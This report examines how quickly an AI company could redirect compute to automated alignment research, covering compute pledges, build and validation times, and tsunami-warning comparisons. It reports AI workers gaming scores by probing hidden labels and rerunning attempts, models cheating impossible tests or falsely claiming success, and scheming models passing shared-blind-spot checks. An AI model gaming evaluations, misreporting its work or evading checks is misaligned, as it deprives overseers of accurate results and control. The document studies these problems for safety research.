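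Product engineers moved to automated alignment research already know how to build the software it needs for logging, testing and running thousands of jobs. They are less likely to be able to judge whether an alignment result is sound, and the few people who can would have to spend time teaching them. A sudden transfer may therefore slow the existing alignment team before it helps. The company could do some of that training before any warning.

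### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve compute for alignment. In July 2023 it set up its Superalignment team to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, and pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

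The wording also had weaknesses. OpenAI could have read it as 20 percent in each of the four years or as 5 percent a year. And "secured to date" limited the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of today's stock is 10 percent of the stock a year from now and little more than 1 percent after four years, so OpenAI could have kept the promise as written while safety's share shrank.

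A public commitment from the top of a company doesn't move any chips unless somebody can check the amount and object when it falls short. The lead time for a trigger should therefore allow for a delay between a company announcing a shift in compute and completing it. Later commitments have not specified amounts. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but as Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

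### How much goes to safety now

Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own published figure, about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety work in the week from July 13 to July 20, 2026. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 percent.

Both percentages leave out the chips that serve customers. If training, research and internal use take about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as Tom's Hardware estimates for the first half of the year, 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of the total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead gives the range as 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources and says it went to safety monitoring.

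Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and that Anthropic says it plans its compute as a whole rather than job by job. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company considers the figures conservative and calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

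The 12 percent is mildly encouraging. It is far above the 0.1 percent of AI labor in Cotra's pessimistic example, and it suggests that AI-driven work at Anthropic leans more toward safety than research as a whole does. It doesn't show how much of the work was alignment research, or whether the share was rising. One large safety experiment could make the share quite different from one week to the next.

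Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things for the public, including compute allocation. But the company's July figure for this came out 59 days after the end of the week it covered. For other companies, outsiders mostly rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses and for what. Some of these developers rent most of their compute from other companies.

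### Making a shift visible within weeks

Dean and Larsen propose a system that could reveal a shift much sooner. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which type of chip it used and how long it ran. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, and would identify the AI agent if one started the job. The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

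Next, AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, for example every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't advance capability. It would pick these projects at random, giving those that use more compute a greater chance. An independent auditor would verify the result.

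Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's disclosures before and after it moves compute away from capability research as part of a plan to slow AI progress. None of the percentages describe a real company.

| Use of compute | Example before the shift | Example after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
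| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the company made the whole shift on the first day of a two-week period, the next report would show it 14 days later. If it made the shift halfway through, that report would show about 7.5 percent for research that does not advance capability, and the full 11 percent would appear in the following report, three weeks after the change. Auditing would add some time. If the company promised a shift and didn't make it, that would become visible on the same timetable, whereas OpenAI's failure to deliver its 20 percent took ten months to become public.

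The method would detect large changes better than small ones. Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic version, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a fall in capability research from 66 to 20 percent would be obvious, but a rise from 4 to 11 percent would barely exceed the error. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail of it.

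The category that grows in their example is also broader than alignment. A company could put the extra 7 percent into research that makes models cheaper to run or more pleasant to talk to, provided it didn't make them more capable. Readers would have to check the 30 project descriptions to see whether any of it went to alignment.

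## How long does it take to build alignment tasks that AI workers can do?

Chips taken from customers or capability research can't help alignment until there are alignment tasks to run on them. An AI worker needs a problem, data, a place to run experiments, and a way to tell whether each attempt improves on the last. The 22-week schedule allowed six weeks to build all of this.

A large company would need many such tasks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI workers spent five days on one alignment problem, at a cost of about $18,000. Five percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 is $278 million, enough for more than 15,000 such experiments. Keeping the workers on one problem for longer would waste much of that money. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment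 Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes a week-long run on 96 chips in which the best result came 80 hours before the end and the next 112 attempts failed to beat it.

### What AI workers have done so far

Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model learns from those labels, and the researcher looks for a way to train it that gets past its teacher's mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

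performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the larger model would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct labels. If it reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The AI workers, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the workers could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well.

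Chen and colleagues had AI workers try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and power seeking. For each failure, five workers running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on a small open model. Each test took about half an hour of training on one chip. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

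For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI workers kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that cheap trial and error works on problems that have a score, but weak evidence that AI workers have better ideas. An AI worker cost about $4 an hour in model charges, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

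### The parts of a task pipeline

Before an AI worker can start, someone has to choose a problem on which it can measure progress quickly. Wen's team picked models small enough to train in less than two hours. Chen's team used a model only if it started with a score between 5 and 90 percent on every benchmark for the failure in question, because a model above that range has little left to fix and one below it may be unable to do the task. Many alignment problems are unsuitable because progress on them can't be measured quickly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that important parts of the field consist of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to judge.

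The next step is to build the data and the test environment. Wen and colleagues built three datasets, in which the models had to judge chat answers, mathematical solutions and computer code. They tried to remove accidental clues, for example by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty. But the AI workers found other clues. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often right, and in coding the workers could run the programs to see which worked. The team ended up using only the chat data for the main search and kept the other two datasets for later tests.

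Chen's team saved work by relying mostly on public benchmarks, but they still had to check each candidate. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to make sure the labels were right and the benchmark measured the right failure. They used three to five benchmarks per failure and hid another from the workers. When they tried a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model processes), the workers closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, neither of which the workers had seen.

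The score has to reward what the researchers want. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so workers had to improve every benchmark. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, but this check was coarse. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, and still passed.

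To run many workers, a company needs separate workspaces, a shared store of code and a forum where workers post their results. It also needs trial runs to find out how to organize the workers. Wen's team got better results when it told each worker to explore a different direction, and worse results when it made all of them follow a fixed sequence of steps. Chen's team gave workers different human ideas to start from and saw no benefit. A company probably can't copy the best arrangement from one problem to the next without testing it.

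Keeping AI workers from gaming their scores is the hardest part to schedule, because the people building a task may not see a loophole until a worker uses it. In the weak-to-strong experiment, workers learned hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks workers used, and when the researchers patched the environment, workers found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when workers were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

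Chen and colleagues kept the hidden test data under a separate user account and had another AI read each method's code before it ran. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly workers running the same method again in the hope of a lucky score. In a larger run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected attempts failed because the model refused more harmless requests, which could make it look safer. The highest-scoring of these got 48 points, compared with 22 for the best attempt that passed.

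Finally, people need results in a form they can use. In Chen's pipeline, each worker had to write a short paper on its method before training anything, and could not change it after seeing the score. A monitoring program compared the paper with the code. People then got a ranked list with a readable account of each method, though they still had to decide whether to trust it.

### Do the results carry over to production models?

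Wen's team tested two of the methods found on the chat data on its other datasets. The best method worked on both mathematics and code, while the second worked only on mathematics. The team then took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. The researchers suspect they set the method up badly, but also note that the workers' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

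Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having Claude Sonnet 5 work from the start on the unfinished Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but the comparison favors the AI worker. The worker was optimizing its score on Petri, a tool that audits models through simulated conversations, and the final score also came from Petri. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, a company in a hurry should probably build its tasks around the models it needs to fix, even though each attempt then takes more chips.

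### Automating a process and automating research

Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out, with some adaptation to each case. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas and decides how to test them. In red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, pipeline automation would mean that people write the attack strategy and thousands of AI workers apply it, while research automation would mean that the AI workers invent new strategies and work out which are better.

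Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, thought in April 2025 that the models of the time could already automate many procedures, such as generating tests, red teaming and labeling the features that researchers find inside a neural network. He was much more skeptical about automating research. He expected AI to progress from well-defined 30-minute projects to projects of four hours, then eight hours or more, and eventually months.

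In the 2026 experiments, AI workers proposed their own methods and improved them over several days, which is more than he thought possible with 2025 models. But people chose the problems and defined success. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations where AI workers can improve their scores without exploiting flaws. If so, faster AI workers would shorten the research step of the schedule more than the building step.

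The distinction also affects what a company can do with its chips in the first weeks. Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars' worth of compute into a predictable increase in safety. He has no proven answer, but he suggests training monitoring models against attackers that keep getting better, which he thinks could use a million dollars or more with steady returns. A company could run methods like this on the freed chips while its staff build research tasks.

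### Does alignment get automated later than capability research?

If capability research is easier to turn into tasks, the same AI workers will speed it up first, and the danger will approach while alignment teams are still building their tasks. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts this order based on a scoring exercise. Its author chose five safety areas and five capability areas and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make automation easier. Three AI models also rated them. The author's ratings received 62.5% of the weight, and the models' ratings shared the other 37.5%. The table shows the average for each group of areas.

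| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Held back by labor more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI workers | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
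| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The groups overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities and AI control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is misaligned) both score higher than improvements to pre-training, which need a lot of compute. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0.

Feedback accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the safety areas' feedback were as good as the capability areas', their average would rise to 6.4 and the two groups would be level. A good task pipeline provides this kind of feedback, so on the forecast's numbers, the order depends on how many alignment problems people can score reliably.

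One objection is that capability research also needs taste and creativity. The five capability areas all belong to the current way of building language models, and a commenter on the forecast points out that none of them covers the invention of the transformer, the design behind those models. The forecast's author accepts that it would be much less relevant if progress came from a new approach.

Capability researchers may also lose some of their advantage in feedback. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new version is better could take a very long time, while many safety experiments can still use short conversations. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder alignment failures to appear only when models work on their own for days, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

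Leaving out the risk of sabotage gives averages of 5.4 and 6.3, which doesn't change the order. A weighted sum is a questionable choice, though, because a high rating on one factor can make up for a very low one on another. Alignment theory gets the maximum rating of 10 for not needing compute, but that doesn't help AI workers if nobody can tell a good theory from a bad one. A method that treated feedback as a requirement would put alignment theory even further behind.

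In a passage quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt imagines one year in which AI makes work three times as fast and another in which it makes work ten times as fast. He thinks safety and security work might lose half the benefit to integration delays, the extra effort of working safely and the difficulty of speeding up this kind of work. That would leave about six extra years' worth of progress, in a scenario he calls quite optimistic.

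### An estimate of the build time

Neither Anthropic team reported how long it took to build its pipeline, and no published measurement seems to exist. Wen's team used Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026) covered the results on April 20. The main runs and the write-up therefore took less than three months, unless the team had the model before its release. The datasets may be older. Chen's paper, which covered ten problems and had a similar design and two of the same authors, followed about four months later, in August, but the work on it may have started before April.

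Checking benchmarks takes a substantial part of the time. Ten failures with three to five benchmarks each, plus ten hidden benchmarks, make 40 to 60 benchmarks. At 50 items per benchmark, somebody had to read 2,000 to 3,000 examples and responses. If each took three minutes, one person would need 100 to 150 hours, or roughly three to four weeks, not counting time spent on benchmarks that failed the check.

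Other figures point to a longer time. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought setting up all the infrastructure could take over two years. He was raising money for an organization to do this outside the large AI companies, which already have much of that infrastructure. Hobbhahn imagines a grant of $2.5 million to automate one safety idea, with $1 million for staff. At $250,000 per person, that would pay four people for a year.

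The ranges below are estimates based on this evidence, and the last is little more than a guess.

| Starting point | Estimated build time |
|---|---|
| The company has a working pipeline, and the new problem has public benchmarks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The company has no pipeline, but the problem has public benchmarks | 2 to 4 months |
| People must first invent a way to score the problem | 6 months or more, with no clear upper limit |

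The schedule allows six weeks, which is between the first two rows. If a company starts from nothing and needs 13 weeks, its tasks are ready in week 19 instead of week 12, and its checked results arrive in week 29 instead of week 22. The chips it has moved have no research to run for eight weeks.

More staff would speed up some of this work, because separate teams can build tasks for different problems at the same time. Extra staff would help less with loopholes, which a team has to find and close one after another as its AI workers discover them. AI can already write much of the code for a pipeline, so the estimates for that part may soon be too long. But people still defined the scores in both Anthropic experiments, and that work may not get faster as soon.

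## How long does it take to check automated alignment research?

The 22-week schedule gives validation four weeks. A company can rerun an experiment overnight, or try a new training method on test data that the AI workers never saw, and more chips make both faster. But somebody then has to decide what the results mean for a model stronger than any in the experiments. More chips don't speed up that decision, and they let AI workers produce more results for the people deciding to read. Validation could therefore be the longest stage.

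### From a good score to a safe model

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI, warns of misplaced confidence even without sabotage. It first distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to check, because people recognize a bus in a photograph even if they can't define what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

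Alignment researchers can't give an advanced AI a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose a new method stops a small model from lying in 300 test conversations. A reviewer can confirm that in an afternoon. It is less clear how to check whether the method would stop a much stronger model from lying when a lie would help it, and rereading the 300 conversations won't answer that.

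Training can also leave behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a set of AI-written reports contains 100 errors, and reviewers can spot 90 of them. If the company trains its AI workers to write reports that reviewers approve, those 90 errors gradually disappear and the other ten remain. The reviewers then find nothing wrong and may conclude that the reports are sound.

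AI workers may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI worker that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Current models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI workers take on tasks that are more difficult to verify. Later, alignment methods may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

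### Five checks with one blind spot

A company would combine many results into what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). This estimate can be badly wrong even if every result behind it is correct.

Suppose a company runs five checks, each of which misses a serious flaw 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

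0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent.

If all five checks always miss the same flaws, a flaw gets past all of them 20 percent of the time, and the last four checks add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere between full overlap and independence, but even partial overlap can let through far more flaws than independent checks would. Suppose every check misses the same tenth of flaws, and each misses a ninth of the rest at random. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, but about 10 percent of flaws get past all five, roughly 300 times as many as would get past independent checks. Adding more checks of the same kind would barely lower that 10 percent.

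If the company initially sees a 30 percent chance that its method is flawed, and a sound method always passes, five clean results reduce that chance to about 1 in 7,000 when the checks are independent, but only to about 1 in 13 when the checks completely share a blind spot.

AI workers are likely to share blind spots because many are copies of one model, with the same weights and training data. The people who review their work also share biases. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so all ten fail if the theory is wrong. Shared assumptions can also suddenly stop being true. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable.

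Most sciences survive such errors because later experiments expose them. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. That model would then help assess its successor.

The paper does not measure how strongly the errors of AI workers are correlated, so it does not show whether five real checks are closer to 0.03 percent or to 20 percent. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more optimistic. It proposes about half a dozen largely independent ways to catch misalignment, such as examining a model's internals, attacking it with hostile prompts and monitoring it after release. When one of them finds a problem, the developer returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. The essay predicts that no model of roughly human ability could get past all of them at once.

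Each new attempt takes weeks and gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. If such a model gets through all the checks 10 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of ten such models gets through is 65 percent. If the checks are independent and together miss only 0.03 percent of such models, the probability is 0.3 percent. The essay acknowledges that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could be too many.

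It also suggests a way to find blind spots that the checks share. Researchers who know all the checks would build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. If they succeed, the checks have a common weakness. Failure would be weaker evidence that the checks have no common weakness, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

### Days of expert time for each result

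Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when experts check AI research closely. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was on the personas that language models adopt, and the other was on detecting when new data differ from what a model is used to. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 in model charges, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

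The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The agents supplied code to reproduce all their results, so a check that only reran the experiments would probably have passed both papers. It took an expert to see that the conclusions didn't follow from the results.

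Each review took days even though the experts had already spent months on the same questions, so the study covered only two papers. For a new alignment problem, there may be nobody with that much experience. Better research by AI might not be quicker to review, since a plausible paper with one hidden flaw probably takes longer to judge than an obviously bad one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, so the result is better evidence of how much work expert review takes than of the limits of AI research.

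Expert review also doesn't always give a reliable answer. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A company could ask several experts to review each result, but that would multiply the review time needed.

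### How the backlog grows

Suppose a company has 20 people who can judge alignment research, and each result takes one of them two and a half days. Together they clear 40 results a week. If AI workers finish 100 a week, the backlog after a number of weeks is

backlog = (100 − 40) × weeks

After the six scheduled weeks of research, 360 results are still unreviewed, and the reviewers need another nine weeks to check them. Validation then ends in week 27 instead of week 22. If the company uses more chips to double the output of its AI workers, 960 results are unreviewed after the six weeks, and validation ends in week 42.

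Delays can arise even when reviewers are fast enough on average, because results arrive irregularly and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer who takes a day on average to check each result, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its check is two days if the reviewer is busy half the time and ten days if the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time.

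Even if the company checks only the few methods it intends to use, someone has to choose them, and the highest-scoring methods may exploit a flaw in the test, as in Chen's experiment. The company could ask an AI to select the most important results, but then it would have to trust the AI's judgment about what matters.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of the imbalance. If 10,000 AI researchers each wrote 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. The comparison overstates the problem, since reviewers of human research don't read everything their colleagues think either. But a flaw may be visible only in details that a summary leaves out.

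### What happened to code review

Software companies already face a similar imbalance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with the help of AI. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

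| Measure | Before the increase | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Time within which 90% of the commented changes were finished | 63 hours | 73 hours, after a peak of 114 |

The company avoided an enormous backlog by letting more and more changes bypass careful human review. A company short of time could do the same with alignment research. Its validation would then finish on schedule, but only because the checks were less careful.

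The lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of changes that only undid earlier ones fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. But He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects, and their study covers just one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Faulty software often breaks in ways users notice, whereas an error in a safety assessment may stay hidden until the model has a real opportunity to do harm.

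Other papers report similar evidence. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that organizations are producing AI-assisted changes faster than people can review them, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. However, one of its examples appears to be the same company. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line.

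Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on those pieces stops until they can. This would add time to validation, although auditors would examine only a sample. Companies would also find it harder to meet their schedules by approving research that nobody there understands.

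### Which kinds of research are easier to check?

Carlsmith is more optimistic than the AISI paper, mainly because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. He calls research empirical if experiments can test its claims, and conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. An experiment testing whether a training method reduces deception is empirical, while an argument about which dangers a safety plan has overlooked is largely conceptual. People have a good record of judging empirical science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

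He proposes automating empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, AI workers could run many experiments on ways of reviewing research and keep the methods that help people find errors. He also expects research at the level of top human experts, which is his target, to be much easier to check than the work of a vastly superhuman AI.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues partly about how much the final decision depends on judgment that nobody can test. Carlsmith accepts that combining experiments into a case for safety is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of that work for the first AI able to match top alignment researchers. The AISI paper by Bowkis and colleagues argues that the research involves fuzzy judgments throughout, even in experiments that look clear-cut, because somebody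 has to choose which behavior to test and how to interpret it. If that is right, automating empirical work first would produce many more results without making the final assessment much faster.

### Checking the work or checking the worker

Reviewers can evaluate research directly or evaluate the process that produced it, and Carlsmith points out that people normally do both. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe that the colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer. A reviewer has less reason to believe this about an AI worker, and so has to examine its paper more carefully.

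Researchers would evaluate the process by studying how an AI worker behaves on tasks they can check, examining its internal workings, and trying to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't check. This could save a great deal of time, because one study of a worker would support everything it produces, while direct review must be repeated for each result. But researchers would also have to validate the prediction, and a new model might need a new study. A scheming AI could also behave well while being studied, in which case researchers would have to rely on checking its research directly.

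AI can also help with direct review. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its claude.ai service.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also used AI reviewers. One never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones. Both papers were also bad, so nobody could tell whether it recognized bad research or rejected everything. Another reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. A company would have to test such reviewers on both sound and flawed research before relying on them.

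More elaborate methods divide a hard question into easier ones, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, and that existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

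Hidden test data and automatic reruns can shorten validation now, at least for clear-cut results. Reviewing results while the research continues can also shorten it. Carlsmith suggests that people could step in only when they find a problem, so the AI workers never have to wait. However, the backlog calculation already assumes that review starts with the first results, and the review still finishes five weeks late.

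AI reviewers could remove that delay, but only if the company knows how far to trust them. Suppose they reduce the human time per result from two and a half days to half a day, so the 20 experts can check 200 results a week. If the experts start testing the AI reviewers only after the research ends, and the testing takes eight weeks, they need almost two more weeks to check the 360 waiting results. The total is nearly ten weeks, slightly longer than the nine needed without AI help.

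## What do tsunami and epidemic warnings show about dangers that outrun the response?

No AI company has yet gone through every step from a warning signal to checked alignment results, so any estimate of the total time is partly a guess. Tsunami forecasters and health agencies repeatedly go through comparable steps and record how long each one takes. They also face dangers that can arrive before anyone is ready.

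### How a tsunami warning works

An undersea earthquake can lift or drop a large area of the sea floor, and the water above moves with it. The waves then spread at a speed that depends on the depth of the water:

speed = √(g × depth)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. In water 4,000 metres deep, a tsunami travels at about 710 kilometres an hour. Once forecasters know where the earthquake was, they can use charts of the ocean's depth to calculate when the wave will reach any coast. A coast 6,000 kilometres away across deep water has more than eight hours before the wave arrives, while one next to the earthquake may have only minutes.

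An earthquake's shaking travels through rock much faster than a tsunami travels through water, so a warning can arrive before the wave. But shaking is only indirect evidence of how much water has moved. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes how the agency estimates the wave from the shaking. It simulates tsunamis in advance for many possible earthquakes and stores the results, more than 100,000 of them according to Ozaki (2011), in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*. When an earthquake happens, the agency takes about three minutes to determine its location and magnitude from about 280 seismometers, pick the stored simulation that fits best, and issue wave heights and arrival times for each affected stretch of coast.

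Sensors at sea then show whether the forecast was right. GPS buoys 10 to 20 kilometres offshore measure the height of the sea surface, and pressure gauges on the deep sea floor detect the extra weight of water as a wave passes. These readings are better evidence than the earthquake's shaking because they measure the tsunami itself, but they arrive only once the wave reaches the sensor.

Distant coasts have time to wait for better evidence. Asia Research News reports that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, where a geophysicist looks at the data before any warning goes out, took nine minutes to issue its first warning for the 2011 tsunami. That delay mattered little for coasts that were hours away from the waves. In northeastern Japan, where the large waves arrived after about 44 minutes, it would have taken up a fifth of the available time.

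### March 11, 2011

The earthquake off Japan's Tohoku region was the country's largest since measurements with instruments began. The table shows what the agency forecast for the three worst-hit prefectures.

| Time | Event | Forecast wave height |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake begins | |
| 14:49 | The agency issues its first warning, with heights a minute later | Miyagi 6 m, Iwate and Fukushima 3 m |
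| 14:59 | The agency reports a 0.2 m wave | Unchanged |
| About 15:10 | The sea rises rapidly at a GPS buoy off Kamaishi, in Iwate | |
| 15:14 | The agency raises its forecast | Miyagi over 10 m, Iwate and Fukushima 6 m |
| 15:30 | The agency raises its forecast again, as large waves reach the coast | Over 10 m in all three |

The first forecast was too low because the agency put the magnitude at 7.9. Researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, so the estimate didn't look wrong. The true magnitude was 9.0, which means the earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy. The agency's quick method uses seismic waves that last up to about five seconds each. These waves are hardly bigger in a giant earthquake than in a large one, and the difference shows up in much slower waves.

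A second method does use the slower waves, and normally gives a result after 15 minutes. This time it failed because the strong shaking sent most of the seismometers it relied on off the scale. The agency got a nearly correct magnitude, 8.8, only after the large waves had struck. It later put the time of that estimate at about 15:40, while Ozaki gives 17:30.

The 15:14 forecast therefore relied on the buoys. According to Ozaki, the buoys rose steeply only 5 to 10 minutes before the large waves hit the coast. The places nearest Kamaishi may have had one to six minutes between the new forecast and the large waves. Pressure gauges farther out had registered a wave of more than five metres by about 15:03, but the agency had no procedure for using their readings to update a warning.

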